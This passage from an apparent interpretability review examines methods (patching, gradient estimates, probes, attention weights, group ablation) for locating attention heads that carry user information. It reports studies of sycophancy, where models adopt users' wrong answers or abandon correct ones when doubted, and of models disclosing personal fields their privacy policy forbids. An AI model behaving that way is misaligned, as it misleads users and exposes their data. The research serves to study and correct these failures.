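Chen and colleagues found the opinion heads by patching but did not use the patching scores to decide which to remove first. They reasoned that a head can have several functions, and that patching measures only the part of its output that depends on the opinion, whereas ablation removes all of it. A head with a strong opinion signal could also be one the model needs to answer the question. They therefore zeroed each candidate separately, added the model's accuracy with the opinion to its accuracy without it, and removed heads in order of that sum. Zhang and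 colleagues, by contrast, used a single ablation score to decide both which heads express preferences and which to mask.

The table shows the results of patching several heads together and of removing one head at a time. Chen and colleagues selected only questions for which the model gave the user's wrong answer before any intervention.

| Model | Heads patched together | Share still giving the user's wrong answer | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion, removing one head | Largest loss in accuracy without the opinion, removing one head |
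|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Removing a small set of opinion heads from the Llama model eliminated most of its agreement with users' mistakes and only slightly reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. The Llama result is the strongest evidence so far that a few heads can carry user-specific information, though here that information is a single opinion about a question with a known answer.

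Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, obtained similar results and compared them with results from random heads. They ranked heads by how many changed answers each reversed when patched alone, then patched the top eight together. This reversed 69 to 92 per cent of held-out cases in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although some of the Llama cases had also been used to select the heads. Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

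But only one of their four types of cue was a user's opinion. The others were a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example with the wrong label. The same heads were largely responsible for all four. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads without using one type of cue, those heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of that type's cases in the two models they tested. Many of these heads therefore seem to respond to any hint about the answer, whether or not it concerns the user. The heads also contributed only modestly to sycophancy when the model answered in free text.

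### Cues spread through a conversation

Users often reveal things about themselves without stating them. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. In one version, each of the user's turns contained a cue associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games. In the other, neutral filler replaced the cues. Both versions ended with a request for five film recommendations. The study used 50 pairs for each of nine groups and tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

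The two versions can differ in length, so their tokens do not line up. Yan and colleagues therefore patched only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer and earlier layers have already gathered information from the conversation. They copied the whole residual stream just after the attention block, one layer at a time, from the cued run into the neutral run. They scored each layer by how close the prediction for the next token came to the cued one:

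$$\mathrm{NIE}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}}, p_{\text{cued}})}{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{cued}}, p_{\text{neutral}}) + 0.005}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. NIE stands for "normalised indirect effect", where "indirect effect" has its meaning from mediation analysis. Yan and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 1 and exclude the 40 per cent of pairs in which the cues changed the prediction least.

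This procedure cannot identify heads and is poorly suited to identifying layers, because the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written. After the last attention block, the model processes each position separately, so copying the stream there reproduces the cued prediction exactly, and the score is close to 1 whenever the cues had a clear effect. A high score means that the information has arrived by that layer. To find which layer brought it, one would look for the depth at which the score jumps, or patch each attention block's output separately.

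Yan and colleagues measured how far the cues had moved the residual stream in the ten top-ranked layers. For some groups, this distance still correlated strongly with how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlations were much weaker for cues associated with white users, which did not significantly change any model's recommendations.

They also averaged the shift over conversations to get one direction per type of cue, and subtracted that direction while the model generated text. In Qwen3-8B, for conversations with both race and age cues, strong subtraction lowered the share of recommended films associated with a racial group by 12.8 percentage points. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. But the share of films associated with an age group also fell, by 10.4 points. Across 18 settings in three models, the targeted kind of film became significantly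 rarer in seven, and the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The model may suggest children's films to a user who talks about playground games because it has inferred the user's age or because the films suit the topic. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### From single words to whole profiles

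None of these experiments swaps a single head's activations between users whose profiles consist of their past writing, as Zhang and colleagues' profiles do. The method can extend to such profiles, with some loss of precision.

When two users' profiles differ in length, a head can still be patched at the tokens after the profile. In a headline prompt, the profile comes first, followed by the instruction, the article and the reference headline. Everything after the profile is identical for both users, so a researcher can match those tokens one by one and patch a head at all of them. The profile's own tokens have no counterparts, so a head that summarises a journalist's habits at the end of an old headline would not be patched there. Its effects might still show up in later heads that use the summary.

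Long outputs are also awkward, because the difference between users could appear at any token. *Translation Heads* (2026) deals with this in machine translation by finding the point in the output where the two runs' predictions differ most, and patching there. Another option is to use the loss over the whole reference output, as PCS does. Write $M_{h \leftarrow u'}$ for the model with head $h$'s outputs copied from a run with another user's profile $u'$. The head's score is then:

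$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_{h \leftarrow u'}, x, u, y^*) - \mathcal{L}(M, x, u, y^*)\right]$$

The score is the rise in loss on the user's actual text when one head's activations are replaced with those from a run on another user's profile. Computing it for LLaMA-3-8B takes $1{,}026N$ passes, compared with $1{,}025N$ for PCS, because each example needs one extra pass to collect the other user's activations.

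A harder problem is that a user's profile has no minimal counterpart, meaning a profile that differs from it in only one attribute. Changing "Asian" to "Indian" alters one attribute, but two journalists' profiles can differ in subject, tone, capitalisation and headline length at once, so it's unclear from a high score which difference the head carries. Rewriting one journalist's headlines in another style, with the subjects unchanged, would produce a cleaner pair, but the rewritten profile would no longer be a real user's.

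Scores for single heads may also be inaccurate when several heads change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that a head that adds 0.5 to a logit difference might add a different amount once an earlier head has changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot detect this, because it doesn't produce the combinations of states that would reveal it. They propose remeasuring the later head's effect after changing the earlier head. For one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62 per cent, so single-head scores remained largely accurate there. Nobody has run this test on heads that carry user information.

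Model size limits the conclusions too. The persona heads come from a model with 1 billion parameters, and the opinion heads from models with 7 to 9 billion. Larger models may not concentrate user information in equally few heads, since Gupta and colleagues found a greater spread in a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Estimating the scores from gradients

Patching every head takes about a thousand runs per example. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. If $a$ is a head's output for one user, $a + \delta$ its output for another and $m$ the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, then:

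$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly to the swap. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimate with real patches in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the full range of effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20 per cent on two tasks and 53 per cent on recalling facts. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by the estimate.

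Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang correct for it by adding a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They can compute the term without building the matrix, using one more backward pass per head. With the correction applied in five steps, the errors in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 3.5 and 6.5 per cent on the two easier tasks, but only to 49 per cent on factual recall. The size of the term relative to the first estimate also indicates which heads need correcting. In one test, correcting only those heads gave 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation.

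The estimate can still produce a good shortlist. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B the top 20 heads by attribution and the top 20 by full patching overlapped by 95 per cent, although the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between the two methods in one model (r = 0.09).

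The gradient estimate could be less accurate when swapping a whole profile. Its leading error grows with the square of $\delta$, the change in a head's output, while the estimate grows only in proportion to $\delta$, so doubling $\delta$ doubles the relative error. Two users' profiles will often differ by far more than the single name or token that Zhang and Wang changed. A sensible procedure would be to use gradients to narrow a thousand heads to perhaps a hundred, then patch those and a random sample of the rejected heads. The sample would indicate how many good heads the estimate had missed.

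## Scoring a head by what can be read from it

Ranking heads by ablation or patching takes about a thousand runs of the model per example. Reading takes one unmodified run, which produces every head's activations and attention weights, and a researcher can rank the heads from those. Such a ranking can show that a head's output differs between users or that the head attends to the profile, but it can't show on its own that the model's answer depends on either.

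### Probing heads for a user's privacy preferences

Some hotel guests would want an assistant booking their room to mention a disability so that the room is suitable, and others would not. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, built the benchmark P3Bench around such preferences. Each of its invented users has 26 personal fields, such as name, allergies and social security number. The prompt contains all 26 fields, a task, and a policy that lists which fields the assistant may share, followed by a request for one field.

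There are four policies. Privacy-Max permits only the name, and Contact-Open adds the phone number and email address. Health-Open permits the name and ten fields about age, health and habits. Preference-Open permits the name and six fields such as hobbies, favourite food and pets. Task and policy together put each question in one of three disclosure states:

- **Disclosure:** the task needs the field and the policy permits it, so the model should give the value.
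- **Policy-Refusal:** the task needs the field but the policy forbids it, so the model should refuse.
- **Base-Refusal:** the task doesn't need the field, so the model should refuse whatever the policy.

Models often fail to follow the policy. On average, Qwen2.5-7B behaved as it did without a policy in 51 per cent of the cases where the policy should have turned an answer into a refusal, and Gemma-3-4B did so in 74 per cent.

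To find heads that might correct this, Kim and colleagues used probes. For each policy, they took 100 examples of each state from three users and recorded every head's activations at the last token of the prompt. They then trained a logistic regression on each head's activations to predict the state. This classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

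They ranked the heads by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With two classes, AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores two disclosures at 0.9 and 0.6, and two refusals at 0.7 and 0.2. It orders three of the four disclosure-refusal pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With three states, AUROC is usually calculated by averaging several comparisons of this kind.

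Only a small share of the heads had high scores. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the selected heads are mostly beyond layer 20. Kim and colleagues suggest that decisions about disclosure draw on higher-level meaning. Their method, REPAIR, then edits these heads' outputs, which improved compliance more than editing random heads did.

A high AUROC doesn't mean that a head encodes the user's policy, however. Each probe is given examples from only one policy, so the correct state depends entirely on the task and the field requested. Under Privacy-Max, every disclosure involves a request for the user's name, and no policy refusal does. A probe could therefore separate the two perfectly using a head that encodes only which field the question mentions, because the probe can learn from its training labels which fields the policy permits. The examples also have little variety. Three users and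 eight task scenarios allow at most 24 different requests for a name, so a set of 100 must contain repeats.

The probes worked on new users. In Qwen2.5-3B, a majority vote of the selected heads identified the right state for 87 to 99 per cent of test questions, depending on the policy. But the 17 test users face the same 26 fields in the same eight scenarios, so recognising the question would still be enough to identify the state.

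A better test would keep the question fixed and change the policy. Kim and colleagues partly did this with a second version of REPAIR, which trains one set of probes on examples from all four policies. The phone number should then be disclosed under one policy and withheld under the other three. The question alone still reveals a lot about the correct response, though, because every policy permits the name and none permits seven of the fields, including the social security number.

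Kim and colleagues also divided the selected heads in Qwen2.5-3B by role. They measured the accuracy of each head's probe on disclosures and on refusals, and compared both with the averages for the selected heads. Disclosure specialists were above average only on disclosures, refusal specialists only on refusals, and balanced heads on both. Few heads were below average on both, and the mix of roles varied by policy. They conclude that the heads provide complementary signals.

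The division may reflect differences between the probes more than differences between the heads. A probe biased towards predicting "disclosure" will correctly classify more disclosures and misclassify more refusals, even if its head contains the same information as the others. Measuring AUROC separately for each state would remove the effect of this bias.

### Probing for sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used probes to study models that give up a correct answer when challenged. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. The user then expressed mild doubt, for example by asking whether the model was sure. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each head to predict whether the model would abandon its correct answer or keep it,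 then ranked the heads by accuracy on validation examples. Only a small subset of heads scored highly, mainly in the middle layers.

The user expresses doubt in both kinds of case, so to tell them apart a probe must detect something about the model's reaction, not just the user's disagreement. If the activations come from the second answer, the probe could succeed by detecting the wording of an apology. The probe scores therefore don't establish that these heads respond to the user, though they may well do so.

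Attention weights offer some further evidence. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 highest-ranked of Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads with the 32 lowest. They divided each conversation into the question, the first answer, the user's disagreement, the model's apology and its second answer, then measured where the heads attended while the model processed the apology and second answer. The top 32 concentrated on the later parts of the conversation, particularly the disagreement and the apology, while the bottom 32 spread their attention more evenly.

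This pattern could mean that the top heads bring the user's objection into the second answer, or that they mainly continue an apology the model has already begun. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention weights as a diagnostic correlation and do not claim that the weights fully explain the model's decision.

### Why readable information may go unused

Genadi and colleagues also probed whole layers of Gemma-3-4B, with accuracy reaching 99.6 per cent on the residual stream and 97.3 per cent on MLP outputs. They then shifted the activations in the direction that the probes associated with keeping the correct answer. Without intervention, the model abandoned 40.7 per cent of its correct answers. Neither shift reduced this figure, which was 41.2 per cent after shifting the residual stream and 43.9 per cent after shifting the MLP outputs. This suggests that probe accuracy is a poor guide to influence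 on the model's answers, although the shifts may have failed because their direction or strength was wrong.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives three reasons to be cautious about probe results. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property being studied. For example, a probe for a privacy policy could detect which field was requested. Later layers may also never use the information the probe finds, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Genadi and colleagues found that non-linear probes gave high scores to more heads than linear probes did, and they suspect that some of the additional heads are only correlated with sycophancy.

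Many heads can also score highly on a probe because of a single head. Once one head has written information about the user's taste into the residual stream, any later head that reads the same position may reproduce that information in its own output.

Other experiments show how often a probe can read information that the model fails to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies models that fail to report information in their prompts. On trials where the model had answered wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer picked the correct answer out of about 50 candidates 74 per cent of the time.

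Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained models with two layers and one head per layer to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested the current position was, yet removing that information from the residual stream had almost no effect on accuracy. Further tests suggested that the information plays some part in directing attention.

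Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, and ranked the features in two ways: by their alignment with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" output was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore had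 some influence on the answer, but less than the shared ones.

Probes can also miss components that matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Patching the object tokens in the middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. Similarly, a head could help personalise an answer by passing on an intermediate signal, such as where in the profile to look, that a probe for the user's taste wouldn't detect.

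### Comparing average outputs

A researcher can also do without a classifier and compare a head's average output under two sets of prompts. Izawa and colleagues did this for their six personas. For each one, they used five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other neutral, and combined them with 20 questions. They averaged activations over the tokens of the model's responses, then subtracted the neutral average from the persona average. If $f$ stands for this difference, $f(\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell))$ is the persona vector for the attention block in layer $\ell$. The head contribution score is the dot product of one head's part of that vector with the whole:

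$$s_{\ell,i} = \left\langle f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^O_{\ell,i},\; f(\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell)) \right\rangle$$

The block's output is the sum of its heads' terms, so the scores in a layer add up to the squared length of the persona vector. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2), which makes a persona vector of (4, 0). Their scores are 12, 4 and 0, which add up to 16. The third head scores 0 even though its output changes with the persona, because that change is at right angles to the persona vector. A head whose contribution has a component opposite to the persona vector gets a negative score.

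Scores from different layers aren't directly comparable, because the persona vectors differ in length. Izawa and colleagues therefore chose the layer first. The persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed stable. In each of those layers, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. The numbering for Llama is uncertain, because the paper also lists a head 0, and a layer with 32 heads can't have both a head 0 and a head 32.

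A head can have a large dot product just because its output is large, but repeating the ranking with cosine similarity, which ignores length, identified the same heads. Removing high-scoring heads sharply weakened the persona. The method is harder to apply to Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, where no single layer stood out as clearly.

These personas belong to the model, not the user. The same formula could produce a vector for one journalist by comparing prompts containing that journalist's profile with prompts containing other journalists' profiles. Each user would need a separate vector, because opposite tastes would cancel out in an average, as they can in the Preference Contribution Score.

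Izawa and colleagues average over text that the model writes itself, and that text differs between the two conditions. Once a reply has started with a joke, a head that picks up the tone from the reply could score highly without attending to the system prompt. For user profiles, running the model on the same reference output after each profile would avoid this problem.

### Measuring attention to the profile

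Attention weights are the easiest thing to read, because they show directly which tokens a head draws on. *Attn-GS* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used them to shorten long user histories. It measured how strongly the last token of the prompt attended to each sentence about the user, averaged over all the heads in a layer. This average can rank sentences but not heads, because it is the same whether one head out of 32 puts all its weight on the profile and the rest put none, or every head puts about 3 per cent there. Ranking heads would require keeping their weights separate and adding up each head's weight on the profile's tokens.

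In one task, a model had to pick which of five films a user watched next. Before fine-tuning, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters attended most to the user's age, gender and occupation. After fine-tuning on the task, it also attended much more to film titles, followed by the user's ratings. To check whether these items were useful, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o different parts of the user's history. It chose correctly 48.4 per cent of the time from basic information, titles and ratings, but 39.0 per cent of the time from the items that had received little attention, such as genres and plot summaries.

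The attended text was therefore more informative, but because one model supplied the attention weights and another made the choices, the result doesn't show that the Llama model used what it attended to. The second task, LaMP's scholarly titles, gives a reason not to assume that it did. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave publication dates about as much attention as the author's earlier titles, although the titles were clearly more useful for writing a new one.

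In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured attention to study over-personalisation, where an assistant brings up personal details that the question doesn't call for. Their benchmark has 1,700 test items based on 20 users' conversation histories. In Qwen3-8B, tokens from retrieved memories received on average more than twice as much attention as tokens from the user's question, after adjusting for length. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may lead directly to over-personalised answers.

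That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the attention. They also report that attention became more balanced when the model first filtered the memories for relevance. In their example, filtering had replaced the memories with a note that there was no relevant context, so the memories were no longer in the prompt and could not receive attention.

The way a head computes its output explains why attention to a profile token need not move the token's content. If head $i$ gives token $m$ the weight $a_m$, that token contributes the following to the residual stream:

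$$a_m\, v_m\, W^O_{\ell,i}$$

Here $v_m$ is the value vector that the head computes for the token. The contribution depends on the transformed value $v_m W^O_{\ell,i}$ as well as on the weight. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed value of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

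Even a large contribution from a position may not reflect the word there. By the middle layers, the residual stream at a full stop could contain a summary of the preceding headline. The stream at the word "comedy" might supply only the fact that the word is a film tag, which the head would copy for every user who had tagged a film. Information about the user can also reach the answer through a head that doesn't attend to the profile, if an earlier head has moved that information to the instruction after the profile.

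In the experiment on brackets, Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, and accuracy fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. To test personalisation in the same way, a researcher could stop one head from attending to the profile while leaving its other links in place, then measure how much performance drops. This would test whether the head's attention to the profile affects the output, instead of only measuring how strong that attention is, and would take about as much compute as ablation.

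### What each score costs and supports

The table compares these scores with those based on interventions, including the Preference Contribution Score of Zhang and colleagues. The compute figures are for $N$ examples in LLaMA-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Reading scores take little enough compute to be used to narrow down the heads before patching, but a shortlist based on probes could leave out heads that affect the answer without containing readable information about the user.

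| Score | What it measures | Cost | Sense of "carry" it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Contribution Score | Rise in loss when the head is missing | $1{,}025N$ runs | The answer gets worse without the head |
| User-specific part, $S(h)$ | Share of the profile's benefit lost with the head | $2{,}050N$ runs | The answer gets worse without the head, counting only the profile's benefit |
| Activation patching | Change in output after swapping in another user's activations | $1{,}026N$ runs | The head passes on a difference between users |
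| Gradient estimate of patching | Approximate size of the same change | $2N$ forward and $N$ backward passes | The same as patching, less reliably |
| Probe accuracy or AUROC | How well a classifier predicts a user property from the head | $N$ runs and 1,024 small classifiers | User information is readable from the head |
| Head contribution score | Alignment of the head's average change with its layer's | $N$ runs, plus writing the responses | A difference between prompts is readable from the head |
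| Attention to the profile | Weight the head puts on profile tokens | $N$ runs | None alone; it shows where the head could get information |

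## Masking groups of heads: controls, backups and side effects

All these scores measure heads one at a time, but the claim about preference heads concerns a set of them. The effects of removing each head separately may not add up to the effect of removing them together, so testing a selected set requires removing all its heads at once.

### Why separate effects do not add up

Suppose two heads, A and B, affect the logit of "comedy" for a user who likes comedies. The table gives invented figures for how much that logit falls after each removal, depending on how the heads are connected.

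| Connection | Without A | Without B | Sum | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Backup: A adds 0.5, and B adds 0.4 only if A is missing | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chain: B adds 0.5, using information from A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Opposition: A adds 0.5 and B subtracts 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When one head can back up another, masking each head separately gives scores that are too low. A ranking based on these scores could leave out both heads, even though masking them together lowers the logit by 0.5. When the heads form a chain, the single-head scores count the same contribution twice. When the heads have opposing effects, masking them together can hide two large effects because they offset each other.

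In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found backups in language models. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which might encourage redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the prediction improved without the head.

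One cause of self-repair is that later components often cancel part of what earlier ones write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and this causes a later component to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured this in GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. After three heads that copy the name to the output were removed, two heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

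Normalisation also causes some self-repair. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30 per cent of self-repair, so some apparent backups are side effects of removing the head.

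They also argue that partial repair seldom changes which heads rank highest, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads near the cut-off, meaning those ranked close to $K$ in a top-$K$ set, are the most likely to be misclassified.

### Zero or average

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the part that varies with the prompt, while mean ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Optimal ablation instead replaces the output with the constant that minimizes the loss.

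Rushing and Nanda advise against zeroing a head's output because it changes the size of the residual stream more than other ways of masking a head. They examined one head in a small model, at the tokens where it contributed most. Zeroing the head made the normalisation amplify the other logits at all of those tokens, while substituting the head's output from unrelated text did so at 91 per cent of them.

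The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduced performance by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation.

For user profiles, the researcher must also decide which prompts to average over. An average over many users' prompts keeps what the head does for everyone and removes information specific to one user's profile. But an average over one journalist's prompts would keep that journalist's habits and mostly remove information about the particular article.

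Removing a head at the wrong point in the code can matter more than either choice. The attention block multiplies the heads' results by an output matrix, which mixes them, so a researcher has to remove a head before that step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested zeroing a slice of the block's final output instead. On a copying task, the resulting scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and none of the five highest-scoring heads were the same.

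### Controls for a selected set

The test should use examples that were not used to choose the heads. The top ten of 1,024 noisy scores will include some heads that scored high by chance, and their apparent effect will shrink on new data. If the claim is about users in general, the test should also use new users.

Removing any ten heads may do some damage, so the selected set should also be compared with several random sets of the same size. A single random set could mislead, since removing five random heads in the GSM8K experiment lowered performance by 6.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.8. The random heads should also come from the same layers as the selected ones, in case heads in those layers matter more in general.

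*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used 1,000 draws for each kind of control. The average effect of its five selected heads, measured one at a time on held-out examples, gave p = 0.001 against both kinds, meaning that at most about one draw in a thousand matched it. The evidence that these heads were specific to the task was still not robust. A larger effect than random heads shows that the selected heads matter, but they may also matter for other tasks.

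*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measures specificity as the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. It also tests all 31 non-empty subsets of a five-head set, which reveals backups and chains directly. Ten heads have 1,023 such subsets and thirty have over a billion, so researchers would have to sample subsets of larger sets.

The measure of unrelated ability must be sensitive enough to detect damage. When Izawa and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a persona, its MMLU score changed by less than 0.5 per cent for five of the six personas, even when the push was strong enough to make its writing incoherent. Accuracy also stops falling once a model is guessing, whereas the log-probability of the right answer can keep falling with further damage.

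For user profiles, the most informative comparison is with the same prompts without the profile. The user-specific part $S(h)$ can also be measured for a set of heads. It is then the amount of the profile's benefit that disappears when the researcher removes all the heads together. The invented figures below continue the earlier example, in which the profile lowers the loss from 2.60 to 2.10.

| Heads removed | Loss with profile | Loss without profile | Benefit of the profile |
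|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Ten selected heads | 2.45 | 2.65 | 0.20 |
| Ten random heads | 2.13 | 2.62 | 0.49 |
| Ten heads needed for fluent text | 2.60 | 3.10 | 0.50 |

The benefit in each row is the loss without the profile minus the loss with it. Removing the selected heads eliminates 60 per cent of the benefit and otherwise does little damage. Removing the heads needed for fluent text raises the loss with the profile more, but leaves the benefit intact.

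### Removing style modulation heads in sequence

Izawa and colleagues tested, as a group, the persona heads they had found with the head contribution score. They call these style modulation heads. They gave Qwen2.5-7B system prompts that induced a persona, then zeroed high-scoring heads in layer 20, followed by those in layers 15 and 19. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each reply showed the trait. In a separate check, three human judges agreed with its ratings in 92.8 per cent of comparisons.

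The trait scores fell sharply, but removing random heads did not cause a similar drop. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, also held steady after the removals in layers 20 and 15, but apparently not after those in layer 19. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trait scores also fell quickly, and all three measures of general ability held steady.

This is good evidence that the heads matter for personas and are not needed for everything else. The questions differed from those used to find the heads, but the system prompts were the same. Izawa and colleagues don't report how many random sets they drew or whether they matched the sets by layer.

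As a further control, they removed high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect on the persona, and the trait scores barely changed. But their plot seems to show the scores after removing these heads in addition to the earlier ones. If so, the scores may already have been too low to fall much further.

### Sycophancy heads that may overlap

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, removed heads from Gemma-2-9B while it played characters who agree with others for different reasons: to keep the peace, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The characters faced 948 situations involving social pressure. As with the personas, the trait belongs to the character, not to a user. The researchers tested 96 heads in six layers and measured how much each removal changed the next-token prediction. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions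 are identical.

They describe heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 and head 5 in layer 18 as a hub whose members can substitute for one another. Their evidence is that masking some pairs of heads together had a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. For heads 10 and 11, the joint effect was 24 per cent of the sum. The other such pairs they list combine head 5 with heads outside the hub.

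This is weak evidence of substitution. Masking two heads that back each other up should do more damage than their separate scores suggest, not less. KL divergence also complicates the comparison, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If masking each head shifts the logits equally and in the same direction, masking both produces four times the divergence of masking one, or twice the sum of the separate divergences, even if the heads don't interact. If the shifts are equal and opposite, the joint divergence is zero. The ratios for the listed pairs run from 0.16 to 1.74, all of which could occur without interaction.

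Larger groups gave mixed results. Removing the top six heads together had 17 to 24 per cent of the sum of their individual effects, depending on the character, while removing the top ten had 96 to 148 per cent. Removing those ten had only 1.6 to 4.4 per cent of the effect of zeroing a full layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the computation is widely distributed. That may be right, but zeroing a whole layer presumably damages much more than sycophancy, so even heads important for sycophancy might account for a small share of the effect.

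Zeroing head 7 in layer 30 changed the peace-keeping character's output 2.34 times as much as the average for the other two characters, even though it did not stand out on any of the six measures based on attention patterns and output size. Head 12 in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other head, yet removing it barely changed the output.

Jain and colleagues also call head 7 highly specific to sycophancy because zeroing its output had 13 to 23 times the effect of replacing it with its average. That ratio suggests the opposite, because if the average is a good substitute, the model depends mainly on the part of the head's output that stays the same across prompts.

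### Heads that write an answer and heads that cancel it

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer a rule from four labelled examples. For instance, the rule might label a pair of numbers A if their sum exceeds 7 and B otherwise. The task resembles movie tagging with a user profile, where the model also works from labelled examples, but Wang's examples contain nothing about a user.

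Wang first assigned each head a role, using 200 pairs of prompts with the same final question but examples that followed different rules. Wang restored one head's direct contribution from the original prompt and measured how much of the difference between the two runs it recovered. Heads that moved the prediction at least 5 per cent of the way towards the original result are "writers", and those that moved it at least 5 per cent in the other direction are "cancellers". Wang then kept these roles fixed and removed each group on 500 new prompts.

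The table shows two of the six combinations of model and rule type. Each cell gives the change in the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one, then the accuracy. Both models started at 54.6 per cent accuracy.

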